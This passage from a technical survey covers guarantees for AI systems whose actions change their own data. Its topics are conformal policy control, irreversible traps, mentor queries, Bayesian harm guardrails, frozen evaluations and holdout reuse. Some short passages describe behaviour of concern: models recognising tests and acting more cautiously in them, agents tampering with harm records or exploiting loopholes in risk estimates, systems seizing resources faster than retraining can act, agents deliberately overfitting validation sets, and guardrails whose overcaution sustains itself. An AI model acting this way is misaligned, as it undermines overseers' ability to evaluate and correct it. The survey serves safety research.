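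Prinster and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated protein design with 32 initial proteins. With d = 2, coverage stayed above the target in all five design rounds. The method for a single round of feedback fell below the target in rounds two to four, when its ranges were narrower. With a small neural network as the model, d = 3 or 4 was enough for ten rounds, but some ranges were infinite. Limiting how strongly the algorithm could favour particular proteins made the ranges finite and preserved coverage. The approximation also kept its coverage over 70 rounds of active learning guided by the model's uncertainty, while standard conformal prediction and a method that adjusts its ranges after past misses both lost coverage.

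The theorem proves that a valid range exists for any distribution, but computing it requires the relative probability of every order of the data. An agent that designs proteins can supply these probabilities because it chose the proteins itself and the brightness of a given protein does not change. For a lender whose interest rates affect repayment, f also includes the borrowers' responses, which nobody knows. The choices must also be random enough. If the agent in the example never went from b to a, the last measurement would get all the weight and the range would be infinite. A calculation that uses only the last d rounds loses the exact guarantee.

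### Conformal Policy Control

These methods measure the uncertainty about actions that an agent has already decided to take. They do not tell it how far it can safely change its behaviour. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address that question. Their method needs a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most a tolerance α, and a new policy π that someone has optimised for performance. Records of the safe policy's actions and losses serve as calibration data. The method then uses a compromise between the two policies, in which the probability of each action a is proportional to

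min(π(a), β·π₀(a)).

The cap β limits how much more likely an action can become. A very small cap gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

If no action is more than three times as likely under the deployed policy as under the safe policy π₀, the deployed policy's violation rate is at most three times that of π₀, so 2% can become at most 6%. This follows from importance weighting, which computes the deployed policy's violation rate by averaging over actions drawn from π₀. Each violation in the average is multiplied by the action's probability under the deployed policy divided by its probability under π₀, and this ratio is never above 3.

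This bound applies to the ratio after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. In the following example, only action C violates the constraint, and it does so 40% of the time.

| | Safe policy | New policy | β = 3 | β = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 70% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| Action B | 25% | 30% | 55% | 64% |
| Action C | 5% | 60% | 27% | 15% |
| Violation rate | 2% | 24% | 10.9% | 6% |

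With β = 3, the capped values add up to 0.55, and dividing by 0.55 raises C's ratio from 3 to about 5.5. To keep the final ratio at 3, β has to be about 1.41.

The agent can apply the cap by *rejection sampling*. It draws an action a from the new policy and accepts it with probability β·π₀(a)/π(a), or always if that value is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 3, it always accepts A and B but accepts C only a quarter of the time. This requires no retraining, and the agent never has to compute the total of 0.55, which would be impractical if the actions were all possible protein sequences.

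### Choosing the cap

The factor of three is a worst case. To permit larger changes where the data support them, the method estimates the violation rate at each cap by reweighting the safe policy's records. Simply deploying the boldest policy whose estimate is within the tolerance would favour policies that look safer than they are. With enough candidates, some will look safe by luck, just as one of the thousand coin-tossing filters could label every message correctly.

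Prinster and colleagues take two precautions. Each estimate includes one imaginary extra action with the worst possible loss and the largest weight it could have. Without weighting, three violations in 99 actions would count as 4/100. The method also tries caps from smallest to largest and chooses the last one before an estimate exceeds the tolerance. If the estimates for caps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 3%, 4%, 6% and 4%, and the tolerance is 5%, it chooses 2 rather than 4, because the low estimate at 4 may be luck.

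These precautions do not remove the bias completely. For losses between 0 and B, the theorem bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration example replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 6.9%. Some extra term of this kind is necessary in general. In a simpler setting, where the method tunes the loss instead of the policy, the paper constructs a case with three loss functions in which the same selection rule has an expected loss of 1.5α.

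The theorem also assumes that the weights are computed exactly over all orders of the data. In practice, the researchers treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the deployed method does not have the full guarantee.

The cap also limits what the agent can discover. An action that the safe policy never takes has probability zero whatever the cap. If the safe policy takes an action once in 10,000 times, a final ratio of 3 lets the agent take it at most three times in 10,000, and a few hundred calibration records will probably not include it. The method can therefore change how often the agent takes familiar actions, but it does little to help the agent try new ones.

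### What the experiments tested

The medical question answering test used existing answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model. Another model had split these answers into separate claims. A filter removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This loss can rise as the filter becomes stricter. If one of four claims is false and the filter removes a true one, the false share rises from 25% to 33%. Earlier conformal methods for controlling losses assumed that this could not happen. The new selection rule kept the average false share within the target at every level tested, and it kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. Because no policy changed in this test, the result is evidence only for the selection rule, not for control under feedback.

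The active learning test did involve feedback. A learner chose training examples, some of which were forbidden, from three datasets on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. With a tolerance of 20%, the method kept violations at that level while prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without any control.

In a biomolecular design experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial test function built to resemble the structure of real design problems scored them. The share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80% without control. Control let the researchers choose this share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A tolerance of 60% is reasonable when a failure only wastes one evaluation, but not when it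 injures someone. Even a low average failure rate is no protection if a single failure is irreversible.

A fourth test compared the method with a standard technique for constrained optimisation, run at three levels of randomness. The standard technique violated the constraint more often than the 40% target at every level, while the controlled version stayed well below the target with similar or better results.

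### From the average to a high probability

A guarantee on expected loss allows some calibration sets to produce unsafe policies if others produce very safe ones. For example, the violation rate can average 5% if it is zero for half of the calibration sets and 10% for the other half. Under a *high-probability* guarantee, the deployed policy's violation rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, this rules out the first example. But it allows a violation rate of 5% for 90% of calibration sets and 100% for the rest, which averages 14.5%, so neither guarantee implies the other.

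For i.i.d. data, a stricter quantile gives a high-probability guarantee. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the error target α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 scores and α = δ = 10%, this means using the 934th smallest score instead of the 901st. With 99 scores, the correction exceeds 10%, so the formula gives no finite range.

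Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, seek a high-probability bound on risk for an agent that keeps updating its policy. They add a safety margin q to each candidate policy's estimated risk and accept only candidates whose total is at most the risk limit α. If no candidate passes, the agent uses a safe policy. With probability 1 − δ, q must be at least as large as the largest underestimate of risk among all the candidates. When it is, every accepted candidate has a true risk of at most α, so the agent can pick any of them without selection bias.

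Nobody knows the right margin in advance, so Guo and colleagues estimate it by simulation. In each repetition, they multiply each example's contribution to the error by a random number from a normal distribution, add up the results for each candidate and record the largest total. After many repetitions, they use the value that a share 1 − δ of the recorded totals do not exceed. The proof that this works applies only in the limit of many rounds, and it requires a fixed, finite set of candidates, a minimum probability for every action and policies that settle down over time. Conformal Policy Control has a guarantee for finite samples, but it holds only on average.

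They also approximate the weights over all orders in a new way. They make a table with a row for each round's policy and a column for each example. Each entry is the probability that the policy gave to that example's action. They then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, and use the last row as the weights. This is fast but not exact. Suppose the first of two policies picks actions a and b equally often, and the second picks b 75% of the time. If the agent took each action once, the exact probability that b came last is 75%, but rescaling gives about 63%. Guo and colleagues report that the error was small in their tests.

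Their method had the lowest risk in three tasks and met the target as often as required. In one task, a simulated agent diagnosed breast cancer and was allowed to miss 4% of cases. In another, it chose investments and had to avoid the worst option at least 90% of the time. The third task, on safety questions for a language model, involved no feedback because it used a fixed series of models that did not depend on the collected data. A fourth test repeated the filtering of medical claims, also without feedback. The selection rule from Conformal Policy Control retained more true claims in this test but did not keep the false share within the target in the required 80% of trials. An older method for i.i.d. data met that requirement but discarded many more true claims.

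Both kinds of guarantee still average over cases. An agent that errs on 41% of the rarest tenth of medical questions and 1% of the rest has an overall error rate of 5%, but a patient with a rare condition can't rely on that figure. Prinster and colleagues note that guarantees for particular contexts are possible, but only with further assumptions or more conservative bounds.

### When the world responds differently

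All these weights correct for changes in what the agent does. They assume that the same action in the same situation has the same consequences as before, and that the mix of situations does not change. Prinster and colleagues advise monitoring that mix and recalibrating if it drifts.

A self-driving car's own behaviour can make the first assumption fail. If the car starts to accelerate harder, pedestrians may cross differently. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the resulting circularity. The car plans its route around a safety radius that covers most deviations from a pedestrian's predicted path, but the plan affects how pedestrians move, and therefore how large the radius should be.

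They break this circular dependence by assuming a limit on how strongly pedestrians respond. The car starts with a radius wide enough to be safe, follows one plan repeatedly and calibrates a new radius from the recorded paths. Before changing the plan, it increases the radius by the greatest distance the change could move a pedestrian's path. Suppose the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres, and each change of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration moves a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 metres. A new plan that changes acceleration by up to 0.4 m/s² then needs a radius of 1.4 metres. Under further conditions, the plans and radii converge, by the same kind of contraction argument that applies to repeated retraining. The limit of 0.5 metres has to come from knowledge of how pedestrians behave, because recordings made under the old plan contain no responses to the new one.

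## What can be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

The regret bound for exponential weights allowed about 186 excess mistakes in 10,000 rounds. That is a useful guarantee for a spam filter, where each mistake misfiles one message. But if a delivery robot makes a mistake and drives into a canal, it loses every later round as well. A *trap* is a state that the system cannot leave and in which it keeps incurring loss. Guarantees on average loss assume there are no traps, because they count the loss from a mistake only in the round where it occurs.

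### Two doors

Suppose a system must open one of two doors in the first round. One door gives it a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other, the fatal door, gives it nothing in any later round. The fatal door is on the left in world A and on the right in world B. The system has no information about which world it is in, so it opens the left door with the same probability p in both. It therefore opens the fatal door with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These add up to 1, so in at least one world the system opens the fatal door with probability at least one half.

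In that world, the system's expected regret over T rounds, compared with opening the other door, is at least (T − 1)/2, or about 5,000 for 10,000 rounds. The regret per round stays near one half however long the run is, because the system can get evidence of which world it is in only after it has chosen. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a nearly identical example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to either, so a learner can't safely try it or ignore it.

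As with the adversary that reacts only to the first action, ordinary regret does not measure the damage, and no algorithm can keep policy regret low in both worlds.

Positive results therefore need a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues divide the usual ones into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help:

| Assumption | Effect on the two doors |
|---|---|
| The environment resets periodically | The fatal door costs the rest of one episode |
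| Every state can be reached again | The system can leave the bad room |
| Regret counts only from the system's current state | The bad room does not count as regret |
| The system starts with a safe policy or a list of forbidden actions | The system knows which door to avoid |
| The system can ask for help | The system asks before it opens a door |

With resets every 100 rounds, a system can try both doors and lose only about 99 of 10,000 rounds. A racing game also resets, since it puts the kart back on the track after a fall. The second assumption is reasonable for a robot that turns into the wrong street, but not for one that falls down a flight of stairs. Under the third, the damage remains but is no longer counted. Conformal Policy Control relies on prior knowledge, because it starts with a policy that someone has already found to be safe.

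### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises a medical system. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts on its own or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does the same.

The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of surviving the whole run. The product matters because small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% per round is a low average loss, but the chance of surviving 10,000 such rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely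 it was.

As T grows, a good algorithm must shrink to zero both the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help. The first requirement is much stricter than the usual one on regret, which lets total regret grow as long as the average per round shrinks to zero.

The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*: using the mentor's action for input x′ on another input x changes the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Whether this holds depends on how the inputs are encoded. A spot of 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as one of 3 mm. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable encoding would have to put the two spots far apart. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if any departure from the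 mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove this impossible even for smoothed inputs and a class of finite VC dimension.

Local generalisation is still not enough. Suppose the inputs are i.i.d. draws from the interval between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe. The risk of the other action rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which is as steep as L = 1 permits. The mentor knows the safe actions and never fails. The agent runs for a million rounds and asks 1,000 times, so it has no information about at least 9,000 sections. It chooses the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

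Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that, for any algorithm whose share of queries shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance. The number of sections must be much larger than the number of queries but much smaller than the number of rounds. With a million sections in the example, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least about 61%.

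This construction works only if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smoothed. The same conditions make ordinary online learning possible.

The algorithm proposes an action using exponential weights, which it updates on occasional random queries. It then checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action for an input within a distance r of the current one. If not, the agent asks the mentor. Exponential weights limits the number of wrong actions, and the check limits the harm from each to L·r. For example, 200 wrong actions with L = 1 and r = 0.00001 add at most 0.002 to the chance of a catastrophe. For longer runs, the algorithm uses a smaller r, so that the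 total risk shrinks to zero while the share of rounds with unfamiliar inputs also shrinks.

### Earning reward in a world with traps

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to an agent that also has to earn reward, in an environment with infinitely many states, no resets and some states it can never reach again. Earlier regret guarantees with outside help assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. Regret now compares the mentor's run with the agent's separate run from the same starting point. If the mentor opens the good door and the agent opens the fatal one, the agent's regret is T − 1.

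The algorithm stays the same, but local generalisation now means that a wrong action in a familiar state changes the distribution of the next state by at most L·r in total variation distance. If these changes add up to 0.002 over the whole run, the distribution of the agent's state in any round is within 0.002 of the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, this difference reduces the agent's total reward by at most 2,000 over a million rounds. Each wrong action reduces it by at most 1 more, so 200 wrong actions bring the maximum loss to 2,200.

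The regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. With one dimension this is T^(3/4). With ten dimensions, and ignoring constants, the agent would query in about 53% of the first million rounds, and it would take 10⁴⁴ rounds to bring the share of rounds with a query down to 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. An earlier result for infinite state spaces in which every error is recoverable has the same exponent, so the slow rate seems to come from having to cover the space with examples rather than from unrecoverable errors. An initial dataset could reduce the number of queries.

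The agent must also measure the distance to its earlier queries perfectly, which would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. No such detector exists for complex inputs. If the agent mistakes a frozen canal for familiar wet pavement, it will not ask for help.

### Imitation without resets

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, take a Bayesian approach that needs no measure of similarity. They point out that earlier theory of imitation learning, including the analysis of DAgger, assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driver received a new car after every crash. Their imitator runs only once, without restarts. The environment and the demonstrator may both behave randomly and respond to the whole history, so the data need not be i.i.d.

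The imitator starts with a countable list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. In each round, the *top set* contains every policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

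Suppose a car can brake or continue, and the policies in the top set brake with probability 90%, 80% and 60%. The imitator then brakes with probability 60%, continues with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%.

As long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. An action the demonstrator would never take, such as opening the fatal door, therefore has probability zero. Queries add to the probability of other actions. If the imitator asks with probability θ, an action's overall probability is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator. These factors multiply from round to round, so θ has to become small for the imitator's run to resemble the demonstrator's.

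Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true policy has prior weight w, it stays in the top set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. The expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is at most |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³, where |A| is the number of actions. They also prove that any event sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. This holds however bad the event is, whereas bounds on average loss assume that losses have a maximum.

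However, the constants are very large. With two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the true policy stays in the top set with 99% probability, but the bound on the sum is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. The imitator could ask the demonstrator for help in a tenth of all rounds, over more than 10¹⁸ rounds, without exceeding that bound. With the same values and a run of 1,000 rounds, the bound on the probability of an unwanted event falls below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause the event with probability less than about e^(−17,000,000).

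The imitator did much better in a small simulation, in which it chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate policies. Each run lasted 32,768 rounds, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

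The true policy was on the imitator's list in this simulation, as the theorems require, but a real person's behaviour is unlikely to match any program on a list exactly. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a main weakness of their results, along with the need to choose α without knowing w.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A Bayesian learner can also check actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives upper bounds on the probability that an action causes harm, so that a guardrail can reject it if the bound is too high. The learner assigns weights to a countable list of theories about the world, each of which predicts a probability of harm. The true theory is unknown but must be on the list with a positive prior weight.

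For i.i.d. data, the learner multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the harm the theory predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product as the bound. With enough data, the true theory almost surely has the largest weight. A theory with a smaller weight can then match or exceed the true theory's product only by predicting more harm, so the chosen prediction is a valid upper bound on the harm the true theory predicts.

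The method can fail before that point. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 10% and predicts harm with probability 50%, so the product of the two is 5%. Another theory has a weight of 80% and predicts harm with probability 10%, so its product is 8%. The learner uses the theory with the larger product and reports a bound of 10% for an action that is harmful half the time. Bengio and colleagues prove that some number of observations is enough but do not say how many.

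If the data depend on the system's own actions, the true theory may never come to dominate, but with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. Each observation multiplies the inverse of this weight by the probability that the whole weighted list of theories gave the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave it. Under the true theory, this ratio averages at most 1, so the inverse weight behaves like the fortune of a gambler whose bets are fair or worse. The probability that such a fortune ever grows by a factor of 1/δ, which here means the weight falling to δ times its prior value, is at most δ.

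If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ = 5%, its weight stays above 0.05% with 95% probability. When it does, and α is slightly below 0.0005, the true theory is always in the top set as Cohen and colleagues' paper defines it. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is then an upper bound on the true probability, for every action in every round at once. This holds however the data depend on earlier actions, as long as the true theory is on the list.

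The guarantee can require rejecting almost every action. In the two-door example, both theories start with equal weight, so the bound for each door is 100% and the guardrail rejects both. Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten actions whose rewards were unknown. The simulation ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. When α was small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was near 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. There were 1,024 equally probable candidate vectors for the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, well within the range where the guardrail rejected almost every action.

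When the guardrail permitted actions with a risk of up to 10%, explosions still occurred even though the risks were known exactly. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the probability of at least one explosion is 93%. Keeping the total risk below 5% over 25 actions requires limiting the risk of each action to about 0.2% and also allowing for the chance δ that the bounds fail.

Overcaution can also perpetuate itself. A theory that wrongly predicts harm from an action would lose weight if the system took the action and nothing happened, but the guardrail blocks the action. Similarly, a bank that never lends to some applicants can't learn whether they would have repaid. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. They list other open problems, including how to compute the weights for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in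 an approximate estimate of risk.

A system that changes its own data might also tamper with the record of harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "someone recorded harm". If α is small, both theories remain in the top set with high probability until the recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

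### When no single decision matters much

AI alignment researchers sometimes exclude traps by assuming *low stakes*, which means that only the average quality of many decisions matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers can then train the system on the situations it encounters. When the distribution shifts, the system does worse for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

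Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total value if all later decisions are good, and let k be the number of rounds before new data affect the system's decisions. The goal is a total value over T rounds within order ρk√T of what a well-aligned system would achieve. If ρ = 1, k = 1 and T = 10,000, this is a loss of about 100, or 1% of the maximum total if each round is worth at most 1. If retraining takes 50 rounds, the loss could reach 5,000. For the two doors, ρ is about T, so the bound is greater than the largest possible loss.

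Gradient descent satisfies a regret bound of this kind when the loss is convex. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the argument relies on experience rather than proof. The argument also assumes that no system can corrupt its training or seize resources faster than people can retrain it. Even when each decision has low stakes, many bad decisions can add up to a disaster if people cannot tell which ones are bad, because retraining will not correct them.

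A regret bound also compares the learner only with the rules in its class. Suppose a robot's rules can all recognise dry pavement but none can recognise ice. In the first winter, the best rule in the class will fail about as often as the learner, so regret stays low while the robot keeps slipping. Retraining solves the problem only if some rule in the class works well on the inputs still to come. That rule does not have to work on every conceivable input. But nobody knows in advance which inputs will arise, so developers need a reason to expect the rule to work on them.

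A regret bound limits the total number of excess mistakes but not when they happen, so a system that performs well in training can still make many of them after deployment. If exponential weights has made only 20 excess mistakes in the first 9,000 rounds, the bound of 186 still allows 166 in the last 1,000, possibly in a row. Developers cannot ensure that these mistakes happen during training, because they would have to find every input on which the system fails. In a low-stakes setting, they can tolerate 166 mistakes if corrective labels keep arriving after deployment. But if the first of those mistakes leads into a trap, later labels cannot help.

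## Can i.i.d. conditions be restored by design?

If a developer cannot get a guarantee for a changing system, they can sometimes stop it from changing. Suppose a company stops updating its delivery robot's policy and sends the robot on test trips. Each trip, or *episode*, starts with a new random draw of route, weather and obstacles, and nothing carries over from one trip to the next. The steps within a trip still depend on one another, but whole trips are i.i.d., as whole drives were in imitation learning.

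### A thousand episodes without a failure

If the frozen policy fails in a share p of episodes, the chance of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000, this chance is below 5% whenever p is above 0.3%. A robot that completes 1,000 trips without a failure therefore has a failure rate of at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For large n the bound is roughly 3/n, so it takes about three million failure-free episodes to show that failures occur less than once in a million.

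The episodes have to be independent, which requires a full reset between them. A robot that bends a wheel on trip 40 carries the damage into every later trip. A language model with frozen weights has the same problem if it consults notes it kept on earlier users.

The surroundings must not adapt either. If pedestrians learn that the robot always stops for them and start stepping in front of it, trips after the release come from a different distribution than the test trips. Freezing the policy does not prevent this, but it gives people's behaviour a chance to settle, after which the company can test again.

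Suppose the company then updates the policy, which moves the distribution of episodes by 0.02 in total variation. By the total variation bound, the failure rate can rise by at most two percentage points, so the guarantee weakens from 0.3% to 2.3%. If the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by only 0.001 in every state, these differences can add up to a shift of 0.02 in the distribution of 20-step episodes and 0.1 in that of 100-step episodes. Another 1,000 failure-free episodes with the new policy would bring the bound back to 0.3%.

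Repeated attempts also weaken the certificate. A version that fails in 0.3% of episodes has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a company tests 20 such versions, each on fresh episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A bound on the failure rate that allows for 20 attempts is about 0.6%.

Evaluations of language models also depend on freezing the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an evaluation stays valid because users get the same fixed model that the evaluators tested. Under *continual learning*, a model's weights would keep changing while people use it. For example, a model that learns from user satisfaction could come to refuse less and less, even without anyone attacking it, because many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons. The original test of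 its refusals would then no longer describe its behavior. According to the post, the most advanced models did not yet use continual learning at scale.

One proposal in the post is a *drift bound*, which would trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested. For the calculation above, the relevant distance is between distributions of episodes, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model may learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them, which makes the tests less representative of use.

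### Why a test set wears out

Collecting fresh episodes takes substantial resources, so developers usually set aside a fixed test set, or *holdout*, and use it many times. The first result is reliable because the model does not depend on the holdout. But once developers use that result to guide the next version, that version depends on the holdout, which begins to act as training data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so the true accuracy of every classifier is 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. From these, the analyst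 built a classifier using the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

The extra 13 points come from many small chance correlations. A selected attribute has a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, and on its own it would predict about 50.6% of them correctly. Combining 500 such attributes raises the accuracy to about 63%.

If the analyst had fixed 10,001 classifiers in advance, the union bound would put all their holdout scores within 2.5 percentage points of their true values, with 95% confidence. That guarantee does not apply here, because the final classifier depends on the answers to the first 10,000 questions. The union bound would have to cover every classifier that any set of answers could have produced.

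*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) summarises how the worst-case error grows when an analyst asks k questions about averages over n examples. The error is of order √(log k/n) if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, and √(k/n) even if only the last question depends on earlier answers. Adding carefully chosen random noise to every answer reduces √(k/n) to k^(1/4)/√n. For 10,000 questions, the three rates are about 3/√n, 100/√n and 10/√n.

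### Rationing what the test set reveals

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* limits how much information the answers to an analyst's questions reveal about the holdout set. The analyst can examine the training set freely but must send every question about the holdout through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which computes the requested average on both sets. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the analyst receives the training average and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If they differ by more, the analyst receives the holdout average plus random noise, and this uses up one unit of a fixed budget. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering when the budget runs out.

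The noise makes the procedure *differentially private*, meaning that replacing one holdout example hardly changes the probability of any answer. Because the answers depend so little on individual examples, the analyst cannot use them to fit the peculiarities of the sample. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the holdout, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 0.04. When 20 of the attributes did help predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

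In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. However, the constants are very large. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the settings in the proof require about 7 million holdout examples per unit of budget, compared with 2,120 for 1,000 rules fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use and chose less demanding ones in their experiment. The theorem still assumes i.i.d. holdout examples, so a reusable holdout does not protect against a change in the distribution.

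Another approach is to count the possible answers. If the analyst receives only k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k sequences of answers and so at most 2^k final models, which the union bound can cover. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applied this to AI agents that developed models by trial and error. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the first model's measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of its true accuracy and the seventh improvement's is within 4.7 points, with 95% confidence that both bounds hold together. On eight tasks, the agents did at least as well with this feedback as with exact scores.

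The agents could still overfit. In another experiment, the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. A new agent that received only the training data and a short description of the strategy failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. It also failed on 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce a result is a useful but imperfect sign of overfitting.

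Reusing public test sets has led to less overfitting than the worst case suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation, discussed in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained for the same benchmark often make similar predictions, which leaves fewer chance differences to exploit.

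Experience with a single overall score may not carry over to benchmarks with many criteria. Few submissions set a record on a single score, but many more are the best under some weighting when users can weight accuracy, cost and safety as they like, and each of these can reveal something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions k when the number of criteria is fixed, but as √k once the number of criteria is of order log k.

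Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks with thousands of submissions designed to exploit the feedback. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task. The attacker's final entry came first on the test set but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks show that the weakness exists, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often it arises in ordinary development.

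None of these methods works if the test questions were in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some publicly available language models can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from benchmarks. Giving no credit for these questions lowered some models' scores considerably and changed their ranking.

### Random choices, unexposed groups and staged release

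Freezing a system cannot prevent all of its effects on its data, because the company needs it to act on real people. Randomisation can then preserve part of the i.i.d. structure, but it has drawbacks.

Randomised exploration provides labels that the system's own choices would hide. Suppose a lender approves a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject and records that probability, so that importance weighting can correct for the selection. Estimating the repayment rate of these applicants to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 such loans, and therefore about 14,760 applicants who would otherwise be rejected. If 40% of the borrowers default, the lender makes about 295 bad loans. The correction works only if the recorded probability is the true one. If a loan officer vetoes some of the random approvals after an interview, the data again reflect a selection that the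 records don't capture. Exploration is unsuitable where a trial could lead to a state from which the system cannot recover.

An unexposed group shows how the data would look without the system. Comparing random groups can therefore separate exogenous from agent-induced shift, which is impossible from the record of a single run. Suppose the lender gives a random group of borrowers a fixed interest rate whatever the model predicts. In a recession, defaults in this group rise from 10% to 15%, while 24% of the other borrowers default. The recession then accounts for five points of the increase and the lender's pricing for nine. About 3,500 borrowers in each group are enough to measure the difference in default rates to within five points, with 95% confidence.

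This group forgoes any benefit the system brings, and it must be isolated from the system's effects. Drivers who do not use a navigation app, for example, still meet the traffic it diverts. Training only on unexposed people gives the model data from a distribution it cannot influence, but not from the one it will face in use. In the biased-coin example, the model that best fitted the original population did worse in use than the retrained one.

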